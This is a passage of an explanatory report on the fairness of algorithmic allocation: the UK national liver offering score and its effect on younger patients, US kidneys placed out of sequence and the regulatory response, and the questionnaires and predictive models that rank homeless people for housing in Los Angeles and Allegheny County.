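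Studies with longer follow-up don't show such a large advantage for older patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had transplants with people who did not. Transplants added an average of 4.9 years of life for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70 onwards. These averages have a cutoff too, so they probably understate the gains of the youngest, who have the most years left. People who get transplants also differ from those who don't in ways that affect survival. Still, the two middle groups gained almost the same number of years, whereas the median score in the Edinburgh model was nearly twice as high for older patients.

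A short window has advantages. Twenty-year predictions would have to rely on patients operated on decades ago, when treatment was different. A lifetime window would also favour younger patients as automatically as the current one favours older patients, which many people would consider unfair. The length of the window is therefore partly an ethical choice, but it looks like a technical setting, and neither surgeons nor patients can see its effect in a single offer.

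### Deaths and waiting times

The scheme did what its designers intended in its first two years. Allen and colleagues found that significantly fewer patients died on the waiting list than before, and that survival from the day of listing improved. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. Some of these researchers are members of the committee that developed the scheme, but the results come from the national registry, and later registry reports are broadly consistent with them. Comparing the years before and after can't show how much of the improvement came from national sharing and how much from the new score, because both began on the same day.

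NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows patients for longer. Of the adults who joined the list in 2016/17, 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. The share fell to 6% for those who joined in 2018/19, rose to 12% in the first year of the pandemic and was 8% in 2023/24. The share who got a transplant within a year at first rose from 71% to 74% but had fallen to 61% by 2023/24.

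This fall affected age groups very differently. The following shares of patients, calculated by adding up the review's quarterly figures, had a transplant within a year of joining the list.

| Age | Joined 2016/17 | Joined 2018/19 | Joined 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 69% | 79% | 44% |
| 25–39 | 69% | 65% | 49% |
| 40–49 | 69% | 59% | 54% |
| 50–59 | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 73% | 83% | 72% |

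The youngest group has only about 40 patients a year, so its figures vary a lot from year to year. Before the scheme, age barely affected a patient's chance of a transplant within a year. By 2023/24, the oldest group's chance was almost the same as it had been seven years earlier, while the chance for patients aged 25 to 39 had dropped by 20 percentage points. Almost the same number of adults joined the list in both years (924 and 927), but fewer received a transplant within a year, and most of the drop was among younger patients.

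Those younger patients did not die more often in their first year on the list. Among people aged 25 to 39, the share who died or became too ill fell from about 7% to 4%, while the share still waiting after a year rose from 19% to 42%. For patients aged 60 and over, deaths and removals for illness fell from 13% to 9%. A defender of the score can fairly say that older patients still face the greater risk and that most of the younger patients could wait.

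But waiting harms them in other ways besides putting them at risk of death. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the 2025 review of the scheme, describes patients who call their time on the list "years lost". The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors usually diagnose before the age of 40. The score considers only whether someone is alive, so a day of severe illness on the waiting list counts as much as a healthy day after a transplant. For the 30-year-old in the example, the 3.5 years without a transplant count in full, even if the patient is too ill to work throughout.

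Some of these patients would have received a liver under the old local system. They suffered a counterfactual harm, meaning that they did worse under the algorithm's decision than they would have under the staff's. Nobody knows whom the local surgeons would have chosen, so nobody can identify the patients who were harmed or the older patients who are alive because of the scheme.

PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a statement from several charities, mentions an adjustment to the algorithm after it had an unintended consequence for patients with liver cancer. In the ninety-month review, 76% of the cancer patients who joined the list in 2016/17 had a transplant within a year. The share was 80% in 2018/19, 55% in the first year of the pandemic and 68% in 2023/24.

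That 68% is higher than the 61% for all adults, but cancer patients are older, with a median age of 61 against 54 for patients with chronic liver disease. Among all patients, 72% of those aged 60 and over and 61% of those in their fifties got a transplant within a year, so 68% is about the rate to expect from the cancer patients' ages alone. The average could still hide a problem for some of them, such as people with fast-growing tumours.

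### What surgeons can still decide

A centre can refuse any liver, and surgeons often have good reasons to override the score this way because they have information it leaves out. The score uses only six facts about the donor. The surgeon also knows how well the liver was working, whether it is damaged, the donor's medical history, how long the organ will spend outside a body, and whether the patient has developed an infection that week.

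Centres often refuse the livers they are offered. Between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first months of the pandemic, 4,910 livers reached the ordinary adult list, and 2,598 of them went to the patients named in the offers. Centres turned down another 2,006 at every earlier stage. These livers entered a fast-track round, in which a centre can choose any suitable patient, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them. Fast-track offers prevent some livers from being wasted, but they also bypass the ranking of patients, a practice that has caused much more controversy in American kidney allocation.

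It is hard to tell how many of the refusals were mistakes. The 777 livers were evidently good enough for someone, but a liver that is too risky for a frail patient may suit a stronger one. Half of the patients who received named offers had no more than two, but 69 had 11 or more and one had 34. A surgeon who keeps waiting for a better liver may harm someone that ill more than an imperfect ranking would. To find out, NHS Blood and Transplant would have to compare patients' outcomes after a refusal with those of similar patients who accepted a similar liver.

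Surgeons can do little about the age gap by refusing offers. A surgeon offered a liver for a very sick 62-year-old has no reason to decline it, and declining would only pass it to the next person in the ranking. The surgeon of a 32-year-old with a low score gets no offer, so has nothing to override. Neither surgeon can tell from their own cases whether the younger patient is unlucky or whether the score is putting thousands of people of the same age at a disadvantage. As in Gothenburg, each file can look correct on its own, because the error, if it is one, is in the length of a window that applies to everyone.

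Transplant centres still choose who receives a liver when the donor's heart stopped before doctors confirmed death. The nearest centre gets the first offer and can pick any suitable patient on its list. These livers made up about a quarter of deceased-donor transplants between 2018 and 2025, but they are roughly twice as likely to fail as other donor livers. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors can give them to people who would wait a long time for an offer through the score. The shares by age in the table include these transplants, so the surgeons' choices have not closed the gap.

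This limited discretion still has a benefit. Because a centre can accept a scored liver only for the person named, a persistent family or a forceful consultant can't get it for a different patient. Under the previous system, a surgeon could correct an unfair ranking or create one, and a patient at another centre would never have known.

### The National Appeals Panel

Patients have to be on the list before they can have a score. They normally qualify by meeting national criteria, most recently updated in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026). Since 2011, doctors have been able to ask the National Appeals Panel to admit someone who does not meet them. Each of the seven centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, which can't take part. An adult's appeal normally succeeds if four centres vote for it.

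The panel looks for a more than 50% chance that the patient will survive five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year or a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. The panel aims to decide ordinary cases within five working days. In the most urgent cases, the centres have 12 hours to respond.

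From 2011 to 2020, doctors submitted appeals for 139 adults and 10 children. The panel approved the appeals for 118 adults and declined those for 19, and doctors withdrew the other two. All ten children's appeals succeeded. Of the 118 adults, 95 had a transplant, ten became too ill after joining the list, two died waiting and two improved. The outcome for most of the rest is unknown.

Of those who had a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. Nationally, the figures for adults who had a planned first transplant from a deceased donor were roughly 95% and 83%. The criteria had evidently missed people with a good chance of benefiting, and specialists who read the individual files could recognise them. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the transplanted patients had a median age of only 39. It also leaves out the people further down the list who would otherwise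 have received those 95 livers.

The panel decides who joins the list but not how patients are ranked, so someone already on the list who thinks their score is too low cannot appeal to it. Approved patients go into the category that fits their condition, and the ordinary rules apply unless they qualify for a special priority group. A 39-year-old can therefore win an appeal and then wait behind older patients with higher scores.

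A panel that decides on individual patients is also a poor way to correct a rule that affects thousands. The panel hears about 15 appeals a year, so it can consider each one carefully. If hundreds of young patients appealed against their scores, it would have to decide whether to move all of them up, which would amount to writing a new ranking. Every successful appeal would push someone else down, and that person would not be represented in the appeal.

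Changing the criteria can help patients for whom no one has appealed. The panel had declined appeals for patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis, among other conditions. The criteria that took effect in March 2026 include an evaluation of transplants for severe alcoholic hepatitis, which should provide evidence about these patients as a group.

### Revising the score

NHS Blood and Transplant has corrected the software before, sometimes quickly. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes brought an untested change to the liver software, which affected how many patients appeared in the ranking. Staff removed the change eight days later. In October 2022, statisticians updated the numbers used in the survival models. In May 2023, after discussion among the doctors who monitor it, the scheme stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although this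 was statistically significant in the model.

The age gap was harder to deal with, because the software was working as its designers intended. In April 2025 the charities asked NHS Blood and Transplant to review the weight given to age, take quality of life into account, publish the calculation and have independent experts check it. According to PSC Support, a review committee's draft report from September 2025 recommended a simpler score based on need, in which age would no longer be an "unadjusted variable". Patients with certain diagnoses would get extra points, patients could look up how their score was calculated, and there would be a way to appeal against a patient's priority as well as their exclusion from the list.

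These proposals would address much of what the charities object to, but a score based on need would also have drawbacks. If older patients really do die sooner at the same stage of disease, removing age completely would lead to more deaths on the list. Repeating the original simulation for each new version of the score would at least show who gains and who loses before the software starts ranking real patients, provided that deaths, waiting times and longer-term survival were reported separately for each age group.

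The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still includes age in the calculation. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Update from Statistics and Clinical Research*, also from late 2025, describes the statisticians as still evaluating and implementing the changes. PSC Support points out that some adjustments agreed under the existing scheme had waited more than five years to be implemented. It wants centres to keep their free choice of the remaining livers until the new system has been shown not to unfairly disadvantage any group.

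## Donor kidneys given out of sequence in the United States

American kidney allocation also starts with a ranked list, but the staff who place the organs can abandon it partway down much more easily than British staff can depart from the liver score. In 2024, nearly a quarter of the kidneys transplanted from deceased donors were given out of sequence, meaning staff skipped patients on the list without offering them the organ. Staff say this saves kidneys that would otherwise deteriorate before anyone accepted them. Federal regulators say that it generally breaks the rules and that waste has risen along with it.

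### The match run

About 90,000 people in the United States wait for a deceased donor's kidney each year. When a donor becomes available, software produces a match run, a numbered list of the patients who could receive that donor's kidneys. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient's position depends mainly on waiting time. Children, patients near the donor and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority.

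The United States has 56 organ procurement organisations, each responsible for a region. They recover the kidneys and offer them to patients in the order they appear on the list. At each transplant centre, a coordinator or doctor accepts or declines on the patient's behalf. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the allocation rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the OPTN.

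A kidney starts to deteriorate once surgeons cut off its blood supply and put it on ice. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, cite research in which refusals because of time on ice, or "cold time", rose substantially four hours after recovery. By then, kidneys at risk of going unused had been offered to fewer than 17 centres on average. Each refusal takes time, which makes the next one more likely.

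The process has also slowed. According to the August minutes of the kidney committee at OPTN (2025), the average time between the first and last electronic offers rose from around 15 hours after the start of the pandemic to 19.7 hours by June 2025. Part of the increase followed new rules in 2021 that spread offers over a wider area. The share of recovered kidneys that were not transplanted rose from under 20% in 2019 to about 28% in 2025.

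### Leaving the list

An organisation that expects to run out of time can stop following the list and phone a centre that often accepts difficult kidneys. The organisation usually makes an open offer, which lets the centre give the kidney to any of its own patients. Staff then enter a bypass code for the patients they skipped.

Suppose the patient in position 28 declines, and the organisation phones a centre whose patients are in positions 150, 400 and 900. The centre picks the patient in position 900, who is well enough for surgery and can reach the hospital tonight. More than 800 people in between get no offer, although some of their doctors might have accepted the kidney.

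The people involved know things that the list leaves out. One doctor on the kidney committee, whose programme gets 70–80% of the kidneys it transplants from open offers, said that a coordinator does not judge an electronic offer as a surgeon or kidney specialist would. He sometimes accepts a kidney through an open offer after his own coordinators have turned it down. He said that a kidney has probably been on ice for 10 to 12 hours by the time organisations start trying hard to place it, and that at some point using the kidney must matter more than equity.

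Organisations also have a reason to hurry because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), another federal agency, judges them partly on how many of their organs surgeons transplant. When organisations objected that they sometimes run out of time, CMS answered that the allocation system's constraints did not justify failing to place a usable organ, according to OPTN's March 2025 reply to HRSA. A discarded kidney therefore worsens the organisation's results, which do not include the loss to a skipped patient. An agency that automates too much can likewise ignore applicants' losses.

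### Who received the kidneys

A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that drew wide attention to the practice counted 342 out-of-sequence transplants in 2020, or 2% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors, and 2,927 in 2023, or 16%. The proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% over the same period, according to *Health Equity*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. CU Anschutz, the medical campus where the study's co-author Jesse Schold works, reports that the recipients tended to be older and were more often men. Schold said it was debatable whether these differences were clinically appropriate. A surgeon may have a good reason to give an older patient a kidney with a short expected life, but no public policy said when that was acceptable.

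In *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, Mohan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of the kidneys placed out of sequence between 2020 and 2023 were in the better half on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI). This index runs from 0 to 100%, and higher values mean that a kidney will probably stop working sooner. The finding suggests that staff did not bypass the list only to save poor kidneys from going unused. A small number of centres performed about a third of the out-of-sequence transplants, so patients listed at those centres had better access to these kidneys.

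Yu and colleagues found that out-of-sequence allocation accounted for 4,595 transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of the total. The median position at which organisations first skipped someone also moved up the list, from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. By position 29, about ten centres had typically received an offer, since one centre can have several patients near the top.

To find out whether kidney quality explained this, Yu and colleagues studied 4,313 donors who each had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Among these donors, the median position of the first bypass was 28, down from 393. The table compares the two kidneys' recipients and journeys, using medians for positions, times and distances.

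| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patient who accepted | 9 | 462 |
| Time on ice | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Distance travelled | 122 nautical miles | 164 nautical miles |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
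| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |

The recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys had spent less time on dialysis and were more likely to have private insurance. Some of this difference would exist without favouritism. People in position 462 have usually waited less than people in position 9, so a kidney that reached position 462 in sequence would also have gone to someone with less time on dialysis. Comparing these kidneys with those accepted in sequence at similar positions on the list would show how much the centres' choices added to the difference.

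The extra time and distance are harder to reconcile with the aim of placing kidneys quickly. Only 14% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to the centre that had already accepted the other kidney from the same donor. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a centre may not want to take the same risk twice. One of the two kidneys may also have a cyst or an injury that the national data don't record. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to transplant, made up 58% of those that went out of sequence. That imbalance is modest, and it can't explain why organisations started skipping patients much earlier than they had four years before.

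The studies in this section share some authors, so they do not independently confirm one another. But OPTN's figures show the same rise. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, put out-of-sequence allocation at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024.

### Whether the bypass saved kidneys

Recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys did about as well as other recipients. After adjusting for age, diabetes, insurance and several other characteristics, Yu and colleagues estimated that the death rate among recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys was 0.84 times that of the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 1.02, so the difference could be due to chance. The ratio for failure of the transplanted kidney was 0.87 (0.70 to 1.08).

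These results are good news for the recipients, but they don't show whether bypassing the list saved any kidneys from being discarded. Suppose 100 kidneys went out of sequence and worked well. If the list would have placed only 20 of them, the bypass saved 80. If the list would have placed 95, the bypass saved five, and the other 95 went to different patients than they otherwise would have. The survival figures would look the same in both cases because they cover only patients who received a kidney. They exclude the patients whom organisations skipped and the kidneys that organisations discarded.

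The additional hours on ice may have done some damage that the equal outcomes hid, because the recipients had spent less time on dialysis before their transplants. Less time on dialysis usually goes with better survival after a transplant, and the analysis did not adjust for it.

The paired design also leaves out most kidneys given out of sequence, since 62% of those in the study came from donors whose kidneys all went out of sequence. In each pair, one kidney was placed by following the list, so there was good reason to think the other could have been too. The kidneys left out of the pairs were of somewhat lower quality on average in 2024, so the argument that they needed rescuing is stronger.

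HRSA's *Staying Compliant* instead points out that non-use rose nationally as organisations bypassed the list more often, and that organisations with higher bypass rates also tend to discard more kidneys. But an organisation that recovers many poor kidneys would probably both bypass the list and discard kidneys more often. OPTN's March 2025 reply cites a study in which the organisations that bypassed the list most had lower-quality kidneys and took more biopsies. Organisations have also been recovering many more marginal kidneys than they used to, and non-use might have risen even further if they had always followed the list.

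The kidney committee's data provide a better guide to how many out-of-sequence transplants plausibly saved a kidney from going unused. In 2023, 64% of kidneys went unused when the donor met at least two of the committee's clinical criteria for "hard to place", and 79% when the donor met three or more. Offering such kidneys directly to a willing centre could greatly improve their chances of being used. Yet only 48% of the out-of-sequence transplants in 2024 would have qualified under the committee's proposed rules, which also covered any kidney still unplaced after six hours on ice. That percentage may change because it was estimated before OPTN adopted its official definition of a bypass. It still suggests that about half of these transplants involved kidneys that were not hard to place by either the clinical criteria or the time limit. Most of those kidneys would probably have been accepted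 for a patient through the list.

### Decisions without a record

The data may not show whether an organisation skipped 800 people for a good reason or as a favour to a friendly centre. Organisations often make offers by phone or text message, outside the official computer system. Ashlagi and Roth note that nobody records open offers that centres turn down, so researchers see only the accepted ones. Organisations also have 30 days to complete their records, and may enter the codes for skipped patients weeks after the transplant.

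Even then, the code may give little information. To find all the bypasses, Yu and colleagues had to search staff comments typed under "Other, specify" for words such as "aggressive" and "open offer". This added more than a million skipped offers to their data. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, a study of transplants from 2021 to 2023, addresses the same problem. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Wisconsin, had no standardised data on why the kidneys received there had been allocated out of sequence.

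Skipped patients are less able to object than the parents in Gothenburg, who at least received a decision letter. Yu (2026) said in an interview in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that a bypassed centre may not know there was a kidney for one of its patients. In that case, the centre can't tell the organisation that it would have accepted the kidney.

Secrecy also makes misconduct hard to rule out. A footnote in an HRSA directive (2025) describes a procurement organisation that sent many organs out of sequence to a local centre with which its chief executive had business ties. Members of OPTN's standards committee thought the number raised concerns about "organ diversion". Nothing suggests that this is typical, but the old records would have made it hard for an honest organisation to prove that its own choices were different.

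Centres have some of this freedom even when an organisation follows the list, because they can decline a kidney for their highest-ranked patient and then accept it for someone lower down. Banning open offers would therefore not stop centres from choosing among their own patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *"List Diving" Skips Top Candidates Awaiting Donor Kidneys* quotes Sumit Mohan, a transplant physician and co-author of both papers by Yu and Mohan's group, as calling it "an open secret" that some centres apply their own criteria.

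### A list that changes with the evidence

Ashlagi and Roth, economists at Stanford, think the list causes some of the delay. The software sets the order before surgeons have removed the kidneys. If the donor was young and healthy, for example, younger patients get priority. A biopsy may then show that the kidney is of poor quality, but the organisation must still offer it to those younger patients first. Many of the patients' doctors decline, because these patients can wait for a better one.

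They propose an adaptive list, which software would reorder after each refusal using the latest information about the kidney, including biopsy results, time on ice and the pattern of refusals. In the research they cite, 28% of kidneys went unused overall. This rose to 35% when one centre had declined a kidney for several of its patients at once before it was recovered, and to 88% after five such refusals. When a centre had declined for a single patient, only 12% went unused. Surgeons may first decide whether a kidney is suitable for anyone, and only then consider the particular patient.

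With an adaptive list, a patient who drops from position 29 to position 300 after a bad biopsy would lose the offer, just as a skipped patient does now. But the move would follow a published rule that applied in the same way to all similar patients. Regulators could check the rule, test it on past donors and change it if it treated some patients unfairly. Staff would no longer need to decide in the middle of the night whom to leave out.

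However, refusals predict whether doctors will take a kidney, which is different from how well it would work. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the position on the list where a patient accepted a kidney did not reflect how the transplant turned out. If a few cautious centres decline a good kidney, an adaptive list could label it as marginal and take it away from the patients who would have benefited most. A list based on the likelihood of acceptance could also penalise patients at cautious centres, who may need a kidney just as much as patients elsewhere. For this reason, Ashlagi and Roth advise against simply making the next offer to whoever is most likely to accept. They want the system to collect patients' preferences between a long wait and a lower-quality kidney, and to test different rules in different regions.

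They also suggest offering a difficult kidney to several centres at once and giving it to the highest-priority patient whose centre accepts. This saves time without letting a centre choose which patient to favour, but surgeons have to evaluate kidneys they may not get. The UK's fast-track system is similar, but the United States has more than 200 centres, far more than the UK, so American organisations would need to send offers in limited batches.

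OPTN's kidney committee worked on a simpler version with fixed thresholds. A kidney would qualify if its donor met two clinical criteria or if it had spent six hours on ice. The software would then apply extra filters based on what each centre was likely to accept (OPTN, 2025, May minutes). The committee estimated that ordinary filters removed 27% of offers and that the extra ones would remove another 32%. They did not disproportionately exclude patients by age, race or sex. Centres could opt individual patients in or out, so willing centres would identify themselves openly instead of relying on an organisation's informal "hot list".

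OPTN's data advisers objected that the criteria were too broad and that nobody could reliably determine how long a kidney had been on ice when an organisation first offered it out of sequence. Committee members replied that the chance of placement dropped steeply at six hours. Such a threshold could reward organisations for working slowly through the first six hours, because they could then use the faster route. Accurate time stamps would make this easier to spot. A quota of bypasses, also discussed below for homeless services in St. Louis, would give organisations another reason to reserve bypasses for the kidneys most at risk of going unused.

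Some early evidence suggests that a formal route can help. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes a revised expedited pathway that reduced non-use by 7% and placed kidneys 290 positions earlier at the median, while following allocation policy. These are the programme's own initial results, and a change in the kidneys on offer could also have affected them.

### The rules since 2025

On 21 February 2025, HRSA ordered OPTN to produce a plan for bringing its members into compliance. HRSA stated that the law requires organisations to make offers to individual patients, not to centres. This rules out the open offer as organisations had been using it. HRSA also called for audits of the "Other, specify" code and for a public tool showing how often patients were skipped.

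Some staff had cited a clause in the federal rules about preventing waste to justify bypasses. HRSA answered that the clause applies only to transplant centres, not procurement organisations. It lets a centre that has received a kidney give it to another suitable patient if the intended patient can't use it. But CMS had cited the same clause when it told procurement organisations that they had no excuse for leaving usable organs unplaced. An organisation could reasonably have felt that HRSA was punishing it for doing what CMS had encouraged.

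OPTN replied that organisations bypassed patients because the allocation system could not handle increasingly complex donors. It proposed to define when organisations could leave the sequence, and estimated that new rules on offers would take 19 to 36 months after HRSA approved the plan.

The official definition came sooner, in June. Under OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a bypass occurs when someone offers, accepts or transplants an organ out of match sequence in a way that is inconsistent with OPTN policy. Analysts identify bypasses by five codes, including "Other". Because the definition covers only deviations that break policy, the count would fall if OPTN approved an expedited route, even if the same patients missed out on the same kidneys. Comparisons of figures before and after such a change would need to include the permitted deviations.

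In August 2025, HRSA told organisations to follow the match run unless they had an approved variance (permission to test a different method), and said that none was approved for expedited placement. The following month, OPTN's executive committee extended the policy that allows such tests until 31 December 2026. Any test would need the board's approval, a time limit and publication on OPTN's website (OPTN, 2025). HRSA also launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement*.

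The pressure reduced bypassing before any new pathway existed. By November 2025, HRSA's data showed a national decline across all organs, according to board minutes (OPTN, 2025). If bypasses had been saving many kidneys, non-use should have risen as bypasses became rarer, unless organisations also changed which kidneys they recovered. Comparing similar kidneys before and after the crackdown would therefore be more informative than the earlier national trend.

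Work on replacement rules has been slow. In January 2026, OPTN's board discussed a draft that would require a valid offer to be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a particular patient. It also considered letting several centres evaluate a difficult kidney at once, using the match run to choose between those that accepted (OPTN, 2026). By April, OPTN's working group had developed a standard definition of an offer, criteria for expedited kidneys and a plan for audits, but several parts were still in development or on hold (OPTN, 2026). The board's June agenda listed no vote on them (OPTN, 2026).

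Until the board approves an expedited route, a procurement organisation must follow the match run even when a kidney has been on ice for many hours. It is still under pressure to place more organs. In October 2026, a Florida judge let a federal rule for removing poorly performing procurement organisations go ahead, and Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* warned of further turmoil in the field.

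## Housing for homeless people in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far more homeless people than long-term places to house them. In 2019, staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households but only about 800 places became available, according to the *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). Some places are in permanent supportive housing, which combines a home with services for people with disabling conditions. Others are in shorter programmes such as rapid rehousing, which helps people find a home and pay the rent for a while.

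Allegheny County has no direct measure of who needs housing most. Until August 2020, it ranked homeless people mainly by their answers to a questionnaire. Since then, it has ranked them mainly by a model's predictions from official records.

### The VI-SPDAT

The questionnaire is the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. Moses and Oliva (2022), in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*, trace it to 2013, when the organisations OrgCode and Community Solutions merged their tools. It spread partly because the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had published rules in 2012 requiring local agencies to use a standardised assessment that could identify the most severe cases. By 2015, more than a quarter of the country's roughly 400 local homelessness networks reported using the VI-SPDAT.

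A case manager reads out questions about topics like drug use, violence, debts and exchanging sex for money. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* describes how the Los Angeles version turns the answers into a score. Each of 16 components is worth one point or nothing, and some people get another point for their age, so totals run from 0 to 17. The points are crude, since someone who took an ambulance four times in six months gets the same one point as someone who took it 20 times.

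In Allegheny County, the interview could take 45 minutes. The Centre for Social Data Analytics notes in *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) that some people revealed very private information and still got no housing. Others scored high enough to join the waiting list but too low to ever reach the top.

The makers of the VI-SPDAT also had doubts about it. In 2016, Community Solutions warned against "the Robot Trap", the belief that the tool could replace human judgement. In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* went further, calling for an end to the VI-SPDAT and for a successor designed with equity in mind. OrgCode's reasons included concern about racism and about communities using the questionnaire in ways it had not intended. It also thought that arguments about the tool were distracting people from housing anyone.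 According to CAEH, a Canadian homelessness organisation, OrgCode planned to end its support for the tool at the end of 2022, although nobody had yet released a full replacement.

### Race and the Los Angeles score

Los Angeles used the VI-SPDAT on a much larger scale. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People* lower scores is based on more than 130,000 surveys taken from 2016 onwards. These are the shares of people who scored high enough for the top priority group in 2021:

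| | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people (separate survey) | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The gaps remained after adjustment for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. On every component, Black adults were less likely than white adults to get a point, and the largest difference was for substance use (24% compared with 35%).

To tell whether lower scores reflect bias in the questionnaire, researchers have to compare the scores with what happened to people afterwards, because the groups could differ in how vulnerable they are. A team from the University of Southern California and UCLA made this comparison using county records of jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and deaths. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* reports that Black and Latino people generally got lower scores than white people even when they were more likely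 to suffer such events. The score as a whole was little better than a random guess. By reweighting the questions and cutting them from 35 to 19, the team raised its measure of accuracy by 11% and reduced its measure of bias against Black people from 5.9% to 0.7%.

Some of the bias probably came from what people were willing to tell a stranger. The Markup describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter on Skid Row, who at first scored too low for housing. A couple of years later she took the survey with a case manager she trusted more, spoke more openly about her drinking and mental health, and got a higher score. About a year after that she moved into a studio apartment. Some case managers were known for giving everyone on their caseload a 17. The number of apartments was fixed, so each exaggerated score moved someone with a more honest case manager down the list.

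It's less clear how much the racial gap in scores affected who got housing. Among adults who scored 17, more than 33% were listed as matched to a home and waiting to move in, compared with less than 9% of those who scored 11. But the city and county's homelessness agency, LAHSA, said that the bias did not show up in placements, and in 2018 it had found Black people slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes. The Markup couldn't determine whether the bias affected placements, because the agency's data did not distinguish people placed through the queue from those who had found a home themselves.

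The city council unanimously called for reform soon after the investigation. The Markup reported that by early 2024 LAHSA had stopped requiring scores for interim housing and could prioritise anyone with a score of eight or more for permanent housing, depending on other factors. In July 2024, LAHSA took over matching people to supportive housing from regional staff. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a test of eligibility instead of a position in the queue, and mentions work to bring in the revised survey.

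With a cutoff of eight, case managers have no reason to turn a 12 into a 17, but the difference between seven and eight matters much more. The Markup had already found an unexplained jump in the number of people who scored eight. The CESTTRR team advised against making people ineligible because they scored below a set number. Staff must still choose among everyone who meets the cutoff, and LAHSA began to consider, among other factors, whether people already had the documents they needed to move in. Favoring people who have their documents fills apartments faster, but someone who has lost theirs on the street may need an apartment more.

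### Three predictions and one score

Allegheny County tried to avoid the problem of disclosure by using records it already had instead of asking people. Much of the information collected through the VI-SPDAT was already in the county's data warehouse, which holds records from jails, courts, child welfare, shelters and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Centre for Social Data Analytics found that many people with jail records had told interviewers they had never been in jail.

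The Centre, based at Auckland University of Technology, developed the Allegheny Housing Assessment for the county, which also scores child-protection referrals (discussed below). The housing tool went live on 28 August 2020. It consisted of three models, which predicted whether a person would have each of these within 12 months:

- a booking into the county jail
- a stay in a psychiatric hospital, paid for by Medicaid
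- four or more emergency room visits

The models used age and sex but not race. Each model produced a score from 1 to 20, which the software converted into points: five for a score of 20, four for 18–19, three for 15–17, two for 10–14, one for 5–9 and none for lower scores. The software then added up each person's points, so someone with scores of 20 for jail, 12 for emergency visits and 3 for a psychiatric stay would get 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 points. It used these totals to divide people into ten groups of about equal size, numbered from 1 for the lowest risk to 10 for the highest.

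The designers decided against a single model predicting any of the three events because its score would have favoured people likely to have emergency visits, the most common event. Adding points instead gave the three kinds of harm equal weight, which was as much a judgement about what matters as a statistical choice.

All three outcomes are proxies, so people who can't easily get to a hospital may score too low. The Centre dropped a fourth model that predicted the use of addiction services, partly because getting treatment is a good sign as well as a bad one. It checked the remaining predictions against deaths and found that people who scored 10 were about twice as likely as the others to die within a year.

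The new score predicted its three outcomes much better than the VI-SPDAT. A score's AUC is the chance that it ranks someone who later has, for example, a psychiatric stay above someone who doesn't. A coin toss would have an AUC of 50%. In the original tests, the new score reached 83% for psychiatric stays, 79% for emergency visits and 71% for jail, while the VI-SPDAT stayed between 57% and 59%. This comparison favours the new score somewhat, because its designers built it to predict these events.

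### People with few records

The county's data does not distinguish a man who was in jail in Ohio from one who has never been in jail. Suppose both men slept rough last winter, but the man from Ohio moved to Pittsburgh only in the spring. His arrests and hospital visits are in another state's files, so the models may give him a score of 2 when he would have scored 9 with a complete record. People who have private health insurance, avoid hospitals or are hiding from a violent partner can have similar gaps in their records.

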